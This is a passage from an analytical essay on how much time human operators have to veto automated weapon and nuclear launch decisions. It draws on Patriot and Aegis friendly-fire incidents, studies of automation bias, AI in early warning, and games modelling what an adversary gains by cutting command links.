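Earlier warning can lengthen the veto window, but how much depends on how far the missile has to fly. In Blair's timeline, satellites detect a launch at least nine minutes before the radars do, and without them the president would get no information until minute 10. For India and Pakistan, which are much closer together, Mian and colleagues found that satellites would give about as much warning as radars.

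Chambers and colleagues also recommend better "pre-tactical" warning, meaning signs that an adversary is preparing an attack. Officials could then gather advisers and work out options before any launch, leaving less to do in the few minutes the president has to decide. But signs of preparation are more ambiguous than a rocket plume, and a government that acts on them may alarm a rival that had no plan to attack.

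A second remedy is to stage the response, so that early steps go ahead at once and only the last one waits for a decision. *Playing for Time on the Edge of the Apocalypse* (Ford 2010) describes a Soviet practice of this kind. Western analysts believed that on warning, crews would drive mobile missiles from their garrisons to prepared field positions and only then get them ready to fire. Moving the missiles protected them without committing anyone to a launch.

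Staging fails if people don't know which step is last. After the Tornado was shot down, the Army ordered Patriot launchers kept on standby, so that a person would have to act before anything could fire. According to ARI, which draws on John Hawley's later work on Patriot, a tactical director then told units to bring their launchers to ready status. He meant it as preparation, but the system was in a mode where a ready launcher engaged automatically, and it shot down a second friendly aircraft. He either did not know that ready launchers would fire automatically or forgot under pressure.

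Recallable weapons extend the veto window past launch. Bombers are the main example, but Winnefeld warns that they are a small part of the American force, are rarely on alert, and might lose communications. The delayed-response order he proposes has a similar effect because it separates the decision from its execution.

De-alerting physically delays a launch. If a government takes the warheads off its missiles, for example, crews might need hours, days or even months before they can launch. This leaves time to reverse a bad decision, though it doesn't give a president longer to make the initial one. Ford thinks campaigners put too much weight on de-alerting. He argues that the countries involved found it easy in 1991 because they mostly de-alerted weapons they no longer wanted. He would rather improve missile defences and protect the command network, so that leaders feel able to ride out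 an attack and have less reason to launch within minutes.

Chambers and colleagues, who interviewed 33 specialists and ran two tabletop exercises, add that a government can make better use of the minutes it already has. They suggest training the president's advisers, making displays clearer, and giving briefings in language an elected official can follow. These measures are cheap and carry little risk, but they can't help when the flight time leaves no minutes for a decision.

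### The price of waiting

In Blair's timeline, extra decision time puts American missiles at risk. If the president takes three minutes longer than planned, the five-minute American salvo runs from minute 25 to minute 30, but Russian warheads start landing at minute 27. If missiles leave at a steady rate, up to three-fifths of them could still be in their silos at that point. The United States could still retaliate with its submarines at sea.

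A slower response may also deter less, which is Ford's version of the always/never dilemma. Chambers and colleagues argue that Russia is less likely to attempt a disarming strike if it knows that an American president can launch within minutes. They also argue that many Americans could die because of a delay if an adversary is about to fire again and the president isn't yet confident enough to strike its remaining missiles. They therefore favor keeping the prompt option, although they think an attack large enough to put real pressure on the president is extremely unlikely.

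If an interceptor crew takes an extra 15 seconds to decide, a missile falling at 1.5 kilometres a second (an illustrative speed) comes 22.5 kilometres closer. The crew may lose its chance of a second shot and, if it waits longer, of a first.

### A legal minimum of five seconds

In an April 2026 paper, ARI proposed that Congress require at least five seconds between a machine's recommendation to use lethal force and the engagement itself. The minimum would cover decisions about people and about platforms such as ships and vehicles, where time is not critical, but not systems that stop incoming rockets, shells and missiles. A commander could waive it out of military necessity but would have to notify Congress. The services could require longer windows, for example where there are many civilians or the target is hard to identify.

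ARI picks five seconds, based on two kinds of research. In a laboratory study, drivers taking over from an automated car needed about three seconds to form even a minimal picture of the traffic, and their picture kept improving until about seven seconds. Research on combat identification found that soldiers identified targets markedly worse when position data arrived about ten seconds late. ARI therefore treats three seconds as the minimum and ten as the point where waiting starts to do harm.

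The lower figure is reasonable as a bare minimum, though it comes from driving, where seeing the other cars is much easier than working out whether a track on a screen is hostile, perhaps by checking other sensors. The upper figure is weaker, because late position data and a person taking time to think are different problems. An operator who spends ten seconds studying fresh data is not working from ten-second-old data the whole time.

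One objection is that five seconds is too short to judge anything, and some of ARI's evidence supports it. ARI argues that the Tornado operator, who had less than ten seconds, witnessed the engagement more than controlled it. It admits that a five-second minimum would not fix that problem, and calls five seconds the lower end of the range in which human judgement is possible. In the model above, a five-second window catches about 1 percent of wrongful actions, or 12 percent if operators are twice as fast.

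The opposite objection is that any minimum is too long. ARI concedes that a five-second delay would put American forces at a disadvantage if China or Russia fields weapons that engage at machine speed. It answers that many American systems already work with delays, and that the exclusions cover the cases where there is physically no time to wait. This answer works for incoming rockets but not for a fight between two drones, or two ships, in which the side that fires first wins. Commanders would presumably use the waiver there, so operators would lose the five-second delay in the heaviest fighting, when they are most likely to accept whatever the machine recommends.

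The exclusions also weaken the case for such a low number. If a decision isn't time-critical, a 30-second minimum would do little harm and, in the model, would let humans catch 75 percent of wrongful actions. ARI calls five seconds "small enough to be operationally cheap", which suggests it chose the figure partly for what the military would tolerate.

The proposal is least clear about what a weapon should do when the operator says nothing. ARI says the five-second minimum would make semi-autonomous operation the normal case, which implies that a person must approve each target. But it also says the five seconds preserve some possibility of intervention, and a rule that only required five seconds to pass would allow a weapon to fire after that unless someone objected. If the weapon holds by default, the minimum mainly stops operators from approving by reflex, but if it launches by default,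 the minimum is the only protection. A law that set only the length of the window would leave the default undecided, and the default matters more.

### Does AI add minutes or remove them?

Some analysts think AI could give people more time. Agahi (2026), in *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis*, argues that it could combine satellite, radar and intelligence data faster than human analysts can. It could also compare a suspected launch with the infrared signatures of known missiles and flag sensor readings that look like faults. She cites software that the defence company Northrop Grumman was developing in 2024 to filter out false missile tracks by speed, shape and altitude.

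On Blair's timeline, software that assessed the satellite data instantly would save the three minutes between detection and the first confidence report, giving the president ten minutes instead of seven. It would save little more, because most of the next five minutes goes to reaching people by phone, and the radars can't see the missiles any sooner. Better screening of false alarms might help more than faster assessment, because it could shorten the time people need to recognize a mistake.

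Agahi warns that AI may miss the political context that makes a warning believable or absurd, and that people may act on its output without checking it. Her example is the 2026 war against Iran, in which the US military used AI to identify targets faster. A strike on an elementary school in Minab killed more than 150 people, most of them children.

The main reply is that armed forces may use the time they save to act sooner. In the model, if AI halves the median time to a justified refusal from 20 seconds to ten, an operator with a ten-second window stops 50 percent of wrongful actions instead of 12 percent. But if commanders respond by halving the window to five seconds, the weapon acts five seconds sooner and the share stopped falls back to 12 percent.

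The New Republic's *The AI Ghost in the Nuclear War Machine* describes American interest in "left of launch" operations, which aim to stop an enemy's missiles before they are launched. AI that predicts a launch earlier could give a president more time to think or give planners a reason to strike first. According to War on the Rocks, Pakistan reorganized its defence command after the 2025 conflict and cut the time it needs for military decisions so that it could act and de-escalate early in a crisis.

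When AI saves one country time, it can also leave a rival less time to decide. Al Bayan's *بكين تدق ناقوس الخطر.. «خوارزميات» واشنطن تزلزل الردع النووي* reports a New York Times review of more than a hundred Chinese studies. Chinese researchers fear that American AI could find and destroy China's missiles so quickly that Beijing would have 90 seconds or less to decide, down from 15 to 30 minutes. Some think this could push China towards launch on warning. The United States may not have this capability, but China could still change its procedures out of fear of it.

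In *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI* (War on the Rocks, June 2026), Scharre and Depp say the Pentagon is giving AI in nuclear operations lower priority than AI for planning, intelligence analysis and office work. If nuclear operations do adopt AI, how much decision time it adds will depend on who sets the deadline. A president facing Russian missiles has a deadline fixed by their flight time, so faster assessment could give the president up to three more minutes to decide. In an ordinary targeting cell, the commander sets the deadline and can shorten it whenever the software gets faster.

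## Whether a person who can refuse will refuse

In the window model, anyone with enough time reaches the right answer. But if operators accept whatever the machine proposes, a longer window doesn't help, and the choice of default may not matter much. Such an operator approves the launch out of habit under default-to-hold and doesn't use the veto under default-to-launch, so the weapon fires in both cases.

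Suppose the machine wrongly proposes to fire. Some operators would approve, some would press nothing before the deadline, and the rest would refuse. Default-to-hold fires only if the operator approves, while default-to-launch also fires if the operator presses nothing, so their rates of wrongful firing differ by the share of operators who press nothing. With invented figures, if 60 percent approve and 5 percent press nothing, default-to-hold fires wrongly in 60 percent of cases and default-to-launch in 65 percent, so the default hardly matters. If 10 percent approve and 40 percent press nothing, the rates are 10 and 50 percent. This assumes that operators behave the same way under both defaults, which may not be true.

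### A minute to decide

US Patriot crews shot down two friendly aircraft during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. Hawley, an Army psychologist who led the human-factors review of both shootdowns, writes in *Patriot Wars* (2017) that Patriot's semi-automatic mode is default-to-hold and its automatic mode is default-to-launch.

Shortly before 3 a.m. local time on March 23, 2003, a U.S. Patriot missile battery shot down a British Tornado that was descending toward its base in Kuwait, killing both airmen. *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), the British Ministry of Defence's summary of the RAF inquiry, reports that the jet's flight path matched the Patriot software's very broad criteria for an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. The battery crew's screen showed such a missile coming straight at them. They sent an electronic "friend or foe" query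 and launched after the Tornado did not answer, most likely because of a power failure that its cockpit did not display.

The inquiry found that the crew had about one minute to decide. Americans for Responsible Innovation gives a much shorter time, less than ten seconds from detection to impact, but the inquiry is the better source because it had witness statements and the aircraft's data recorder. In the window model, which uses an invented median of 20 seconds, a minute is enough to stop 97 percent of wrongful actions, yet this crew did not refuse. The inquiry adds that if they had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its path changed.

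Accounts of the battery's mode differ. FlightGlobal (2004) reported that it was in "autonomous mode", which sounds like automatic fire. In the British summary, "autonomous" means that the crew had no direct link to its battalion headquarters, because its communications equipment was still on its way from the United States. The summary does not name the engagement mode, but it states that the crew launched the missile. US Central Command's investigators also concluded that the crew fired, in what they called perceived self-defence (*Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'*, 2004).

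That wording suggests that a person authorized the shot. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024), a study from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), similarly reports that in some of the 2003 incidents Patriot was in semi-automatic mode and an operator confirmed the wrong target. But Hawley writes that a change of procedure after the Tornado was shot down allowed the system to "remain in automatic engagement mode", which suggests it was already in that mode. The published findings don't settle whether the battery was in semi-automatic mode and an operator gave the command it needed to fire, or in automatic mode and the operator didn't use the available veto.

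### The order that meant more than its giver knew

After the Tornado was shot down, commanders had units keep their launchers on standby, which in effect added a default-to-hold procedure to a default-to-launch machine.

Ten days later, on April 2, a Patriot missile killed Lieutenant Nathan White in his F/A-18 near Karbala. By Hawley's account, electromagnetic interference had produced a false ballistic missile track. The tactical director at battalion level ordered launchers to ready, intending only to prepare, but the first available launcher fired at the track. The interceptor's own seeker found no ballistic missile and locked on to the F/A-18.

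Central Command's summary differs slightly from Hawley's account. According to The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004), one battery mistook the jet for an Iraqi missile and told the command centre, which made the same mistake. A second battery then reported it too. The matching reports made the batteries and the command centre more confident, and the command centre ordered two missiles launched. Hawley says the order to bring launchers to ready amounted to an order to engage, so the two accounts may describe the same order. NBC News' *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown* adds that soldiers violated standard launch procedures, but the summary gave no detail. Neither news report names the engagement mode, so the evidence that it was automatic comes from Hawley.

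An operator can also abort a Patriot interceptor in flight, so a veto is still possible after launch. An Army board thought the evidence available at the time justified an abort, and recommended a reprimand for the director. Hawley calls the board's judgment hindsight bias. Central Command said no disciplinary action was warranted.

The commanders had not really switched to default-to-hold, so this case does not show that such a switch fails. A sound hold requires an approval that can't be confused with anything else, and here the command that released the weapon had the same name as an ordinary preparatory step. The Army later came much closer to default-to-hold by adding a control called Weapon Safe, under which operators must explicitly consent to each engagement (*Not by widgets alone*, Armed Forces Journal, 2011).

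The case is stronger evidence against changing defaults in a hurry. In the middle of a war, commanders changed what a familiar order did, and within ten days someone gave that order with the old meaning in mind. Any conditional default carries this risk, because its operators have to know which rule applies when they act. Under Lowther and McGiffin's proposal, a president who forgot switching to automatic mode, or a successor who did not know about the change, could wrongly assume that silence was safe.

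After the F/A-18 shootdown, the Air Force took away Patriot units' authority to fire even in self-defence. They could fire only with specific permission, which Hawley considers impractical against ballistic missiles because there is often too little time to get it. US Patriot units did not fire again in that campaign, but Iraq also launched no more ballistic missiles, so the campaign did not show what harm the strictest hold would have allowed.

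### Why the crews trusted the machine

The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, counted 41,000 coalition sorties in the 30 days of the campaign and nine enemy missiles that Patriot had to engage. Patriot crews probably destroyed all nine. They also hit two friendly aircraft, about one for every 20,000 sorties. American crews carried out only 11 engagements, so 18 percent of them were against friendly aircraft. Friendly sorties outnumbered enemy missiles by more than 4,000 to 1, and at that ratio even a tiny error rate makes friendly aircraft a large share of the targets the system proposes.

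An operator who judged the software by its successes had every reason to trust it, and official training encouraged that trust. The RAF inquiry found that crews learned to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, and had little practice in spotting false alarms. According to *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (Government Executive, 2003), an Army briefing admitted that 12 years of concentrating on ballistic missiles had eroded the skills officers needed to track everything else in the air. *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007) reports that the Army's own inquiry criticised "rote drills" that crowded out judgement.

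The job was also hard to do well. Major General Michael Vane, who asked for Hawley's review, described it as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". People are bad at watching for something that almost never happens, and they need time to understand it when it does.

A contractor's engineer told Hawley that the logic of Patriot's automatic mode came from Safeguard, an American missile defence of the 1970s designed for the opening salvo of a nuclear war. In such an attack, almost anything coming in would have been hostile and a mistake would have mattered less. Under Patriot's early guidance, crews were not supposed to use the automatic mode. They turned to it in the 1991 Gulf War because ballistic missiles left too little time for anything else. Its success there made its use normal.

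The shootdowns don't show how often crews refuse a wrong proposal, because when a crew does refuse, the aircraft lands and there is seldom an inquiry. Hawley mentions anecdotal reports of close calls in 1991 but doesn't count them. The 2003 cases prove only that trained people with time to refuse sometimes don't.

### Aegis, with more people involved

The Navy's Aegis system offers nearly the same choice of modes as Patriot. In one, it identifies threats and waits for sailors to engage them. In another, called Auto-Special, it fires at anything that meets preset conditions unless a sailor stops it. According to the CSET study, Army guidance from 2002 made automatic engagement Patriot's normal mode. The Navy favoured human decisions and assigned several qualified sailors to identify each track, which they could do by hand even with the automation on.

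Navy training also taught sailors to distrust their equipment. A 1991 manual warned that the friend-or-foe system might be faulty and advised sending aircraft to look at a contact that did not reply. If time was short, though, sailors were to assume that the contact was an enemy, so the default under uncertainty leaned toward firing.

In July 1988 the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655, killing nearly 300 people. Kahn and colleagues say that Aegis correctly identified a climbing civilian airliner, while the crew reported a descending military aircraft. Their study says the crew did not seem to recognize the information, but a later paper with the same lead author says the crew rejected it. A clearer display might have helped a crew that misread the data, but a crew that distrusted correct data needed to trust the machine more. Either way, people chose to fire, and a default-to-hold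 design can't stop operators who want to shoot.

The cruiser USS Gettysburg, another Aegis ship, shot down an American F/A-18 over the Red Sea in December 2024 and narrowly missed a second. A Navy investigation blamed a chain of missteps, rushed training and failed equipment, according to Marine Corps Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025). The War Zone's *F/A-18 Super Hornet Shot Down By Navy Cruiser Investigation Findings Released* reports that the ship had trained too little with the rest of its group. The investigators called the captain's decision to engage "neither reasonable nor prudent", Task & Purpose reported. The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* says the crew was also under strain because it had just faced a volley of drones and cruise missiles from the Houthis in Yemen.

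This evidence can't be used to rank the two services' doctrines, because the incidents are few, the missions differ, and the study gives no error rate per engagement. The study does give good reason to think that an organization can make operators rely more or less on a machine without changing the machine itself, so the software's default only partly determines how a weapon behaves.

### What the experiments varied

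Laboratory studies can count refusals directly. Psychologists distinguish two kinds of error that come from relying on automation. In an omission error, a person misses a problem because the machine gave no alert, as a warning officer would by overlooking a real attack that the software failed to flag. In a commission error, a person follows a wrong instruction from the machine, as the officer would by accepting a false alarm.

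Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999), in *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?*, gave participants a simulated flight task. Only some had a computer that monitored the instruments and recommended actions. The computer was very reliable but not perfect, while the instruments were always right. Participants with the computer missed events it did not flag, and followed its wrong recommendations even when their training and the instruments contradicted them. The group without the computer did better at monitoring.

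In *Management-by-Consent in Human-Machine Systems*, Olson and Sarter (2001) had thirty Boeing 757 pilots fly eight simulated descents while air traffic control sent them instructions. Each descent contained a conflict, either because the instruction had incompatible goals or because the automation carried it out inappropriately. The pilots could have refused, but they often failed to notice the conflict and let the action go ahead, especially under time pressure. They were most likely to miss a conflict when the automation did more than they expected, as it did for the Patriot director who asked only for ready launchers.

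*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2024) reports an experiment with 9,000 adults in nine countries. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) describes the design and repeats it with cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point. Each participant had to decide whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile from the shape of its wings and tail. Participants completed five practice rounds, then ten scored rounds of ten or seven seconds each. Part of the aircraft was sometimes hidden. After answering, participants usually received advice from an AI or a human analyst and could keep or change their answer. The researchers randomized whether the adviser was well tested and whether the advice was right.

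Across the nine countries, people changed their answers more readily when the adviser was well tested. Bias also followed a pattern that psychologists call the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people with a little knowledge are overconfident. The cadets did better than the public:

| | West Point cadets | Comparable public |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 236, in May 2025 | 702, in 2022, aged 25 or under with some university education |
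| Correct in practice rounds | 77 percent | 52 percent |
| Followed wrong AI advice, share of all trials analysed | 3.9 percent | 9.0 percent |
| Followed wrong AI advice, predicted share when the advice was wrong | 8.3 percent | 18.2 percent |
| Rejected correct AI advice, share of all trials analysed | 44.4 percent | 45.1 percent |

The fourth row is the most useful for comparing operators, because the headline figures of 3.9 and 9.0 percent include trials in which the AI was right and so could not have misled anyone. In both groups, rejecting good advice was far more common than accepting bad advice. But participants answered before they saw the AI's answer, whereas a Patriot operator sees the system's label first, so this result may be less reassuring than it looks beside the Patriot record.

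None of the four studies varied the default. Skitka and colleagues did not vary the time pressure either. Olson and Sarter did, but they kept every pilot under consent. The aircraft task used two time limits, but these were part of a wider change in difficulty, and the West Point paper reports no separate effect of time. It also asked participants to confirm or revise their answer, so it estimates how often people go along with a bad proposal but gives almost no information about n, the share who would press nothing.

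### The pull of doing nothing

Omission bias, the tendency to judge harm caused by inaction as less bad than equal harm caused by action, is easy to confuse with automation bias, but it has nothing to do with machines. In *Omission and Commission in Judgment and Choice*, Spranca, Minsk and Baron (1991) gave people stories in which someone caused the same harm, with the same intentions, by acting or by failing to act. People often rated the failure to act as less immoral. Citing this and later work, Kahn and colleagues describe the finding as consistent.

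The two biases push in directions that depend on the default:

| | An operator inclined to accept the machine's proposal | An operator inclined to do nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Default-to-hold | Approves, and the weapon fires | The weapon holds |
| Default-to-launch | Lets it run, and the weapon fires | The weapon fires |

Under default-to-hold, an officer's reluctance to act offsets some of their excess trust in the screen during a false alarm. Under default-to-launch, both biases favor firing, because stopping the launch requires action. An officer who doubts the warning has to go against the machine and take personal responsibility for stopping a response that the state has already decided on. If the attack is real, the same reluctance can prevent retaliation under default-to-hold. These biases therefore don't settle which default is better, but they make a veto a weaker safeguard against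 false alarms than a required command, even though both give a person the final say.

In the vignettes, civilians judge everyday blame, but a soldier who does nothing when procedure calls for action may face punishment. The warning crews Blair describes lost their jobs for taking too long over a false alarm. Where inaction counts as dereliction, the tendency to do nothing may be weak, and a crew under default-to-hold might approve a launch promptly to avoid trouble. Nobody has measured whether reluctance to act or fear of punishment for inaction is stronger among people who operate weapons.

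### Training, displays and having to explain

Supporters of human control answer that excess trust comes from poor preparation by armed forces and can be corrected with better preparation. Their best evidence is the cadets, who were less than half as likely as the public to follow wrong advice. The cadets also gave more weight to an adviser's testing record, changing their answers in 8.5 percent of high-confidence cases and 4.6 percent of low-confidence ones. They have more exposure to AI than the public and take courses on working with machines.

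Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison can't show that the courses made the difference. West Point selects its students, more than half of those invited did not complete the survey, and the public sample came from nine countries three years earlier. The cadets were also much better at recognizing aircraft, though the difference in how the two groups treated advice remained after adjusting for that. The cadets were more careful about bad advice but no more willing to take good advice. If that holds for weapons crews, training could reduce wrongful launches without reducing missed attacks.

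The evidence from Patriot covers a longer period and is less encouraging. After 2003 the Army added incidents like the shootdowns to its training and taught crews to question the system's classifications. The Defense Science Board asked for exercises with "unbriefed surprises". Hawley's team ran a demonstration course for soldiers from a working unit, with expert instructors and repeated practice on difficult cases. The team reported good results, though Hawley gives no figures. The Army bought some of the equipment but largely ignored the teaching method. In 2017 Hawley wrote that training was not substantially longer, that soldiers still moved on before they became proficient, and that mistakes like those of 2003 still occurred in tests, particularly when events didn't follow the script.

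So the personnel system may undermine training that could otherwise work. Hawley's comparison with high-reliability organizations is more hopeful, although he did not think Patriot units qualified as such. Air traffic control centres, aircraft carrier decks and nuclear submarines keep people wary over long periods in which almost nothing goes wrong, partly by maintaining a culture at odds with that of their parent service.

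Changes to the display have mixed results too. Weapon Safe changed what the operator had to do, which an extra warning light would not have done. In December 2023 Tesla recalled two million cars to make its driver-assistance alerts more prominent and to add checks on the driver. Drivers could easily ignore the accompanying instructions, according to the CSET study, and American regulators opened a new investigation the following April. More information can also make things worse. A flurry of alerts helped to confuse the crew of Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 although its computer was warning of a stall. A 2025 research review, cited in the West Point paper, found that designs work best when they make people check the machine's output independently. Explanations that are too simple or too demanding can increase misplaced trust.

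Having to give reasons seems to help. In a follow-up study, *Accountability and Automation Bias* (2000), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick found that people made fewer errors of both kinds when they were accountable for their overall performance or for the accuracy of their decisions. An armed force could apply this badly by making officers justify a refusal but not an approval, which would make refusing harder and strengthen the bias the rule was meant to reduce. Requiring reasons for approval would have the opposite effect, but it would take time that a missile-defence crew doesn't have.

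### What carries over to nuclear weapons

The most direct lesson for governments is that the number of independent sources matters more than the number of people who approve. Two batteries and a command centre made the same mistake about the F/A-18, and their agreement made each of them surer of it. A nuclear launch procedure involving many people could fail in the same way if they all rely on the same warning data or on one another.

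Earlier experiments, which the West Point paper summarizes, found that people make more of these errors with an aid that is consistently accurate than with one whose accuracy varies. Patriot crews trusted a system with a record of success. Cold War warning officers worked with equipment that had given false alarms before, and people doubted it in 1979, 1980 and, in Petrov's case, 1983. This suggests that if software removes most false alarms from nuclear warning, as some advocates of AI hope, officers will have less reason to doubt the few that remain. The total number of mistakes could still fall, but the human check would contribute less than it did in the Cold War.

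Time pressure probably makes flaws harder for a president to spot, as it does for pilots. A president with seven minutes and an unfamiliar set of options is unlikely to spot a flaw more reliably than an airline captain flying a routine descent.

The size of these effects does not carry over to a decision about whether to kill millions of people, which has little in common with identifying a wing shape for course credit. The stakes could make a president examine the evidence far more closely, or defer to advisers and screens to escape the responsibility. Automation bias explains why people accept a false report, but it doesn't predict how they will respond to a real attack. An interceptor crew that believes the screen also thinks it is defending itself, whereas someone deciding whether to retaliate may believe the warning completely and still refuse on moral grounds.

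The most important gap in the data is how many officers would press nothing, the only case in which the two defaults act differently. Researchers could estimate this for junior officers at modest cost by putting them at simulated consoles with the same sensors, false alarms and deadline, and randomly assigning half to a machine that fires when time runs out and half to one that holds.

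## What an adversary gains by cutting the link

An enemy can also silence the operator, either by killing them or by breaking the link to the weapons. What the enemy gains depends on the default.

Under default-to-hold, an adversary who silences the human prevents retaliation for as long as the silence lasts. This rewards a decapitation strike if the silence is permanent, but a few hours of silence only delay retaliation.

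Under default-to-launch, cutting the link removes the human veto. An enemy that fears retaliation and knows the system will launch if it hears nothing therefore has a reason to keep the other side's telephones working. Other people have no such reason. Lindsay writes that nihilists who broke into the doomsday computer in *Dr. Strangelove* might set it off deliberately, and that clumsier intruders might do so by accident. A system meant to deter one enemy could therefore let anyone who can break the link start a war, and an accident that breaks the link could start one too.

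Under a conditional default, cutting the link moves the decision from a president, who has advisers and could negotiate, to a general or a few officers in a bunker, who know much less. That suits an adversary who expects them to refuse to launch, but it is very dangerous for one who has misjudged them. Arceneaux's warning about handing over authority early in a crisis also applies here.

### The link-cutting game

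A small game shows how these incentives combine. The defender chooses a default, and everyone knows which one. An attacker then decides whether to cut the defender's links. The defender's forces hear only silence and can't tell an attacker's work from an innocent outage. The defender has three designs to choose from:

- the first holds when the links go dead;
- the second launches when they stay dead past a deadline, without any other evidence, which makes it the crudest kind of dead-man design;
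- the third passes the decision to duty officers.

Suppose the attacker wants to strike and escape retaliation. An unanswered strike is worth 20 to it, and an answered one is worth −80. All the figures in the game are invented.

| What the attacker does | Chance of retaliation | Value of the strike to the attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Strikes with the links intact | 90 percent | −70 |
| Cuts the links of a default-to-hold force, then strikes | 10 percent | +10 |
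| Cuts the links of a conditional force, then strikes | 60 percent | −40 |
| Cuts the links of a default-to-launch force, then strikes | 100 percent | −80 |

An attacker who benefits from a strike only when the chance of retaliation is below 20 percent will strike only a force that defaults to hold. An attacker who wants to start a war between other countries would rather face a force that defaults to launch, because cutting the link makes it launch. Cutting the link to a force that holds gains this attacker nothing, and with a conditional force there is a small chance of war because the officers might panic.

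For the defender, suffering an attack again counts as a loss of 1 and launching by mistake as a loss of 2. Suppose an attacker turns up in 20 of every 1,000 crises. Suppose also that duty officers who hear silence when there has been no attack wrongly fire one time in 20. The defender's losses per 1,000 crises are then:

| Attacker's aim | Innocent outages per 1,000 crises | Default-to-hold | Default-to-launch | Conditional default |
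|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strike and escape retaliation | 1 | 20 | 2 | 0.1 |
| Strike and escape retaliation | 50 | 20 | 100 | 5 |
| Start a war between others | 1 | 0 | 42 | 2.1 |
| Start a war between others | 50 | 0 | 140 | 7 |

If the defender can choose only between the two simple defaults, launching is better only in the first row. Against an enemy planning a strike, launching is better than holding as long as innocent outages happen in fewer than 10 crises in 1,000. This threshold is half the number of crises with an attacker, because a mistaken launch counts double. Against a saboteur, holding is always better.

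The conditional default does best against an enemy planning a strike, but only if that enemy expects the duty officers to fire. If it expects them to refuse nine times in ten, the chance of retaliation falls back to 10 percent and the strike becomes worthwhile again. The defender then suffers the same attacks as under default-to-hold and also risks officers firing by mistake. Requiring a nuclear explosion as well as silence, as Perimeter reportedly did, would remove most of the risk of a mistaken launch, but it would not protect against a saboteur with a nuclear bomb.

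The result also depends on the 10 percent in the second row of the first table, a figure for a country whose command system would not recover from the cut. The figure would be higher for a country with hidden submarines and several ways to reach them.

### An advantage that nobody can mention

Everyone in the game knows that the attacker can cut the links. In a real crisis the target may not know, and Lindsay thinks this is the most dangerous way cyber operations could lead to nuclear war. A government can show off its missiles to make a threat believable, but it has to keep quiet about breaking into an enemy's command network, because the enemy would repair the weakness if it found out. Lindsay calls this the cyber commitment problem.

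It can cause a war even when both governments calculate correctly. Suppose two countries dispute a province worth 100 to each. Each would lose 20 by fighting, whoever wins, and both think they have an even chance of winning, so each expects war to be worth 30. Country A would accept any share above 30, and country B would give up any share below 70, so both prefer any deal in that range to fighting.

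If A secretly gains the ability to disable B's nuclear command, it may raise its estimate of its chance of winning to 95 percent. War is then worth 75 to A, so A will accept no less. B has noticed nothing and still offers at most 70, so no deal is possible. If A explained its confidence, B might offer more, but A would lose its advantage. In a nuclear crisis, the secret ability would probably also reduce the losses A expects from a war, making agreement even harder.

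A's secret access is most useful if B's forces hold when they hear nothing. If B has told everyone that its forces will launch when they hear nothing, A can't count on that access for protection, and a deal may survive. The deal is at risk again if A believes it can also disable the automatic response.

Lindsay also writes that if B discovers the intrusion in the middle of a crisis, it might conclude that an attack has begun. A may have broken in only to gather intelligence, perhaps even to reassure itself that B's deterrent is sound. But a spy uses much the same access as a saboteur, and B would have trouble telling which it had found.

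He stresses that disabling a nuclear command system would be extremely hard, even for the best intelligence agencies, and that all of these routes to war are very unlikely. He sees the greatest danger where a country with a small arsenal and weak cyber defences faces a much stronger one, as North Korea faces the United States. An attacker that overestimates its abilities could still start a war, because its decision depends on how confident it feels.

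### What players did with the power to cut

That confidence appeared in a wargame that Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer ran for *Hacking Nuclear Stability* (2023). Its 580 players formed 115 teams at places including the Naval War College, Harvard, Norway, Thailand and Argentina. Each team of four to six people acted as the cabinet of "Our State", which was in a dispute over a border region with "Other State", an equally strong nuclear power. In the first scenario, Other State stirred up an uprising in the region. In the second, it invaded and was considering using nuclear weapons first.

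The researchers randomly assigned teams to four groups. Teams in the first group learned that they had a cyber exploit, a way into Other State's nuclear command system that would very probably cut off its ability to launch for an unknown length of time. Teams in the second learned that Other State had the same kind of access to their own system. The third group had both the exploit and the vulnerability, and the fourth had neither.

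| What the team had | Put nuclear forces on alert, first scenario | Used its exploit, second scenario | Used nuclear weapons, second scenario |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exploit only | 41 percent | 82 percent | 21 percent |
| Exploit and vulnerability | 38 percent | 92 percent | 11 percent |
| Vulnerability only | 28 percent | None provided | None |
| Neither | 28 percent | None provided | None |

In the game, vulnerability mostly made teams more cautious, although many scholars had expected the vulnerable side to fire first, before it lost the ability to fire. No team cited fear of a cyberattack in its written plan as its reason for using nuclear weapons. Teams that could disable the enemy's command system were bolder, and 39 of the 43 teams that described plans to destroy Other State's nuclear forces included a cyberattack on its command system. A little over 30 percent of the teams that had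 no exploit still included one in their second plan.

The difference between 21 and 11 percent is weak evidence. If the groups were about equal in size, it is roughly six teams against three. The contrast between about nine teams with an exploit and none without one is much harder to attribute to chance.

Several of the vulnerable teams also turned to automation or delegation to protect themselves. One planned to "emphasize dead hand orders" to its nuclear forces so that Other State would see no point in striking first. Another authorized lower-level commanders to retaliate with nuclear weapons for a successful attack on the command network, even if no nuclear weapon had exploded, and intended to tell Other State so. This second policy is close to the crude dead-man design in the link-cutting game, and commanders could trigger it by mistaking an outage for an attack.

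Schneider and colleagues acknowledge the wargame's main limits. They deliberately made the exploit more powerful than a real one would probably be. Other State also never responded, so nobody could find out whether announcing a dead hand would have made it leave the network alone. Players were told that the exploit would stop Other State from launching, and so, in effect, that Other State's forces would hold when cut off. A few teams still did not use it, and one said it wanted to keep Other State's command system working "to avoid unintended effects". Teams that thought silence might trigger a launch would probably have been more careful, but the game did not test this.

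### An enemy that wants neither

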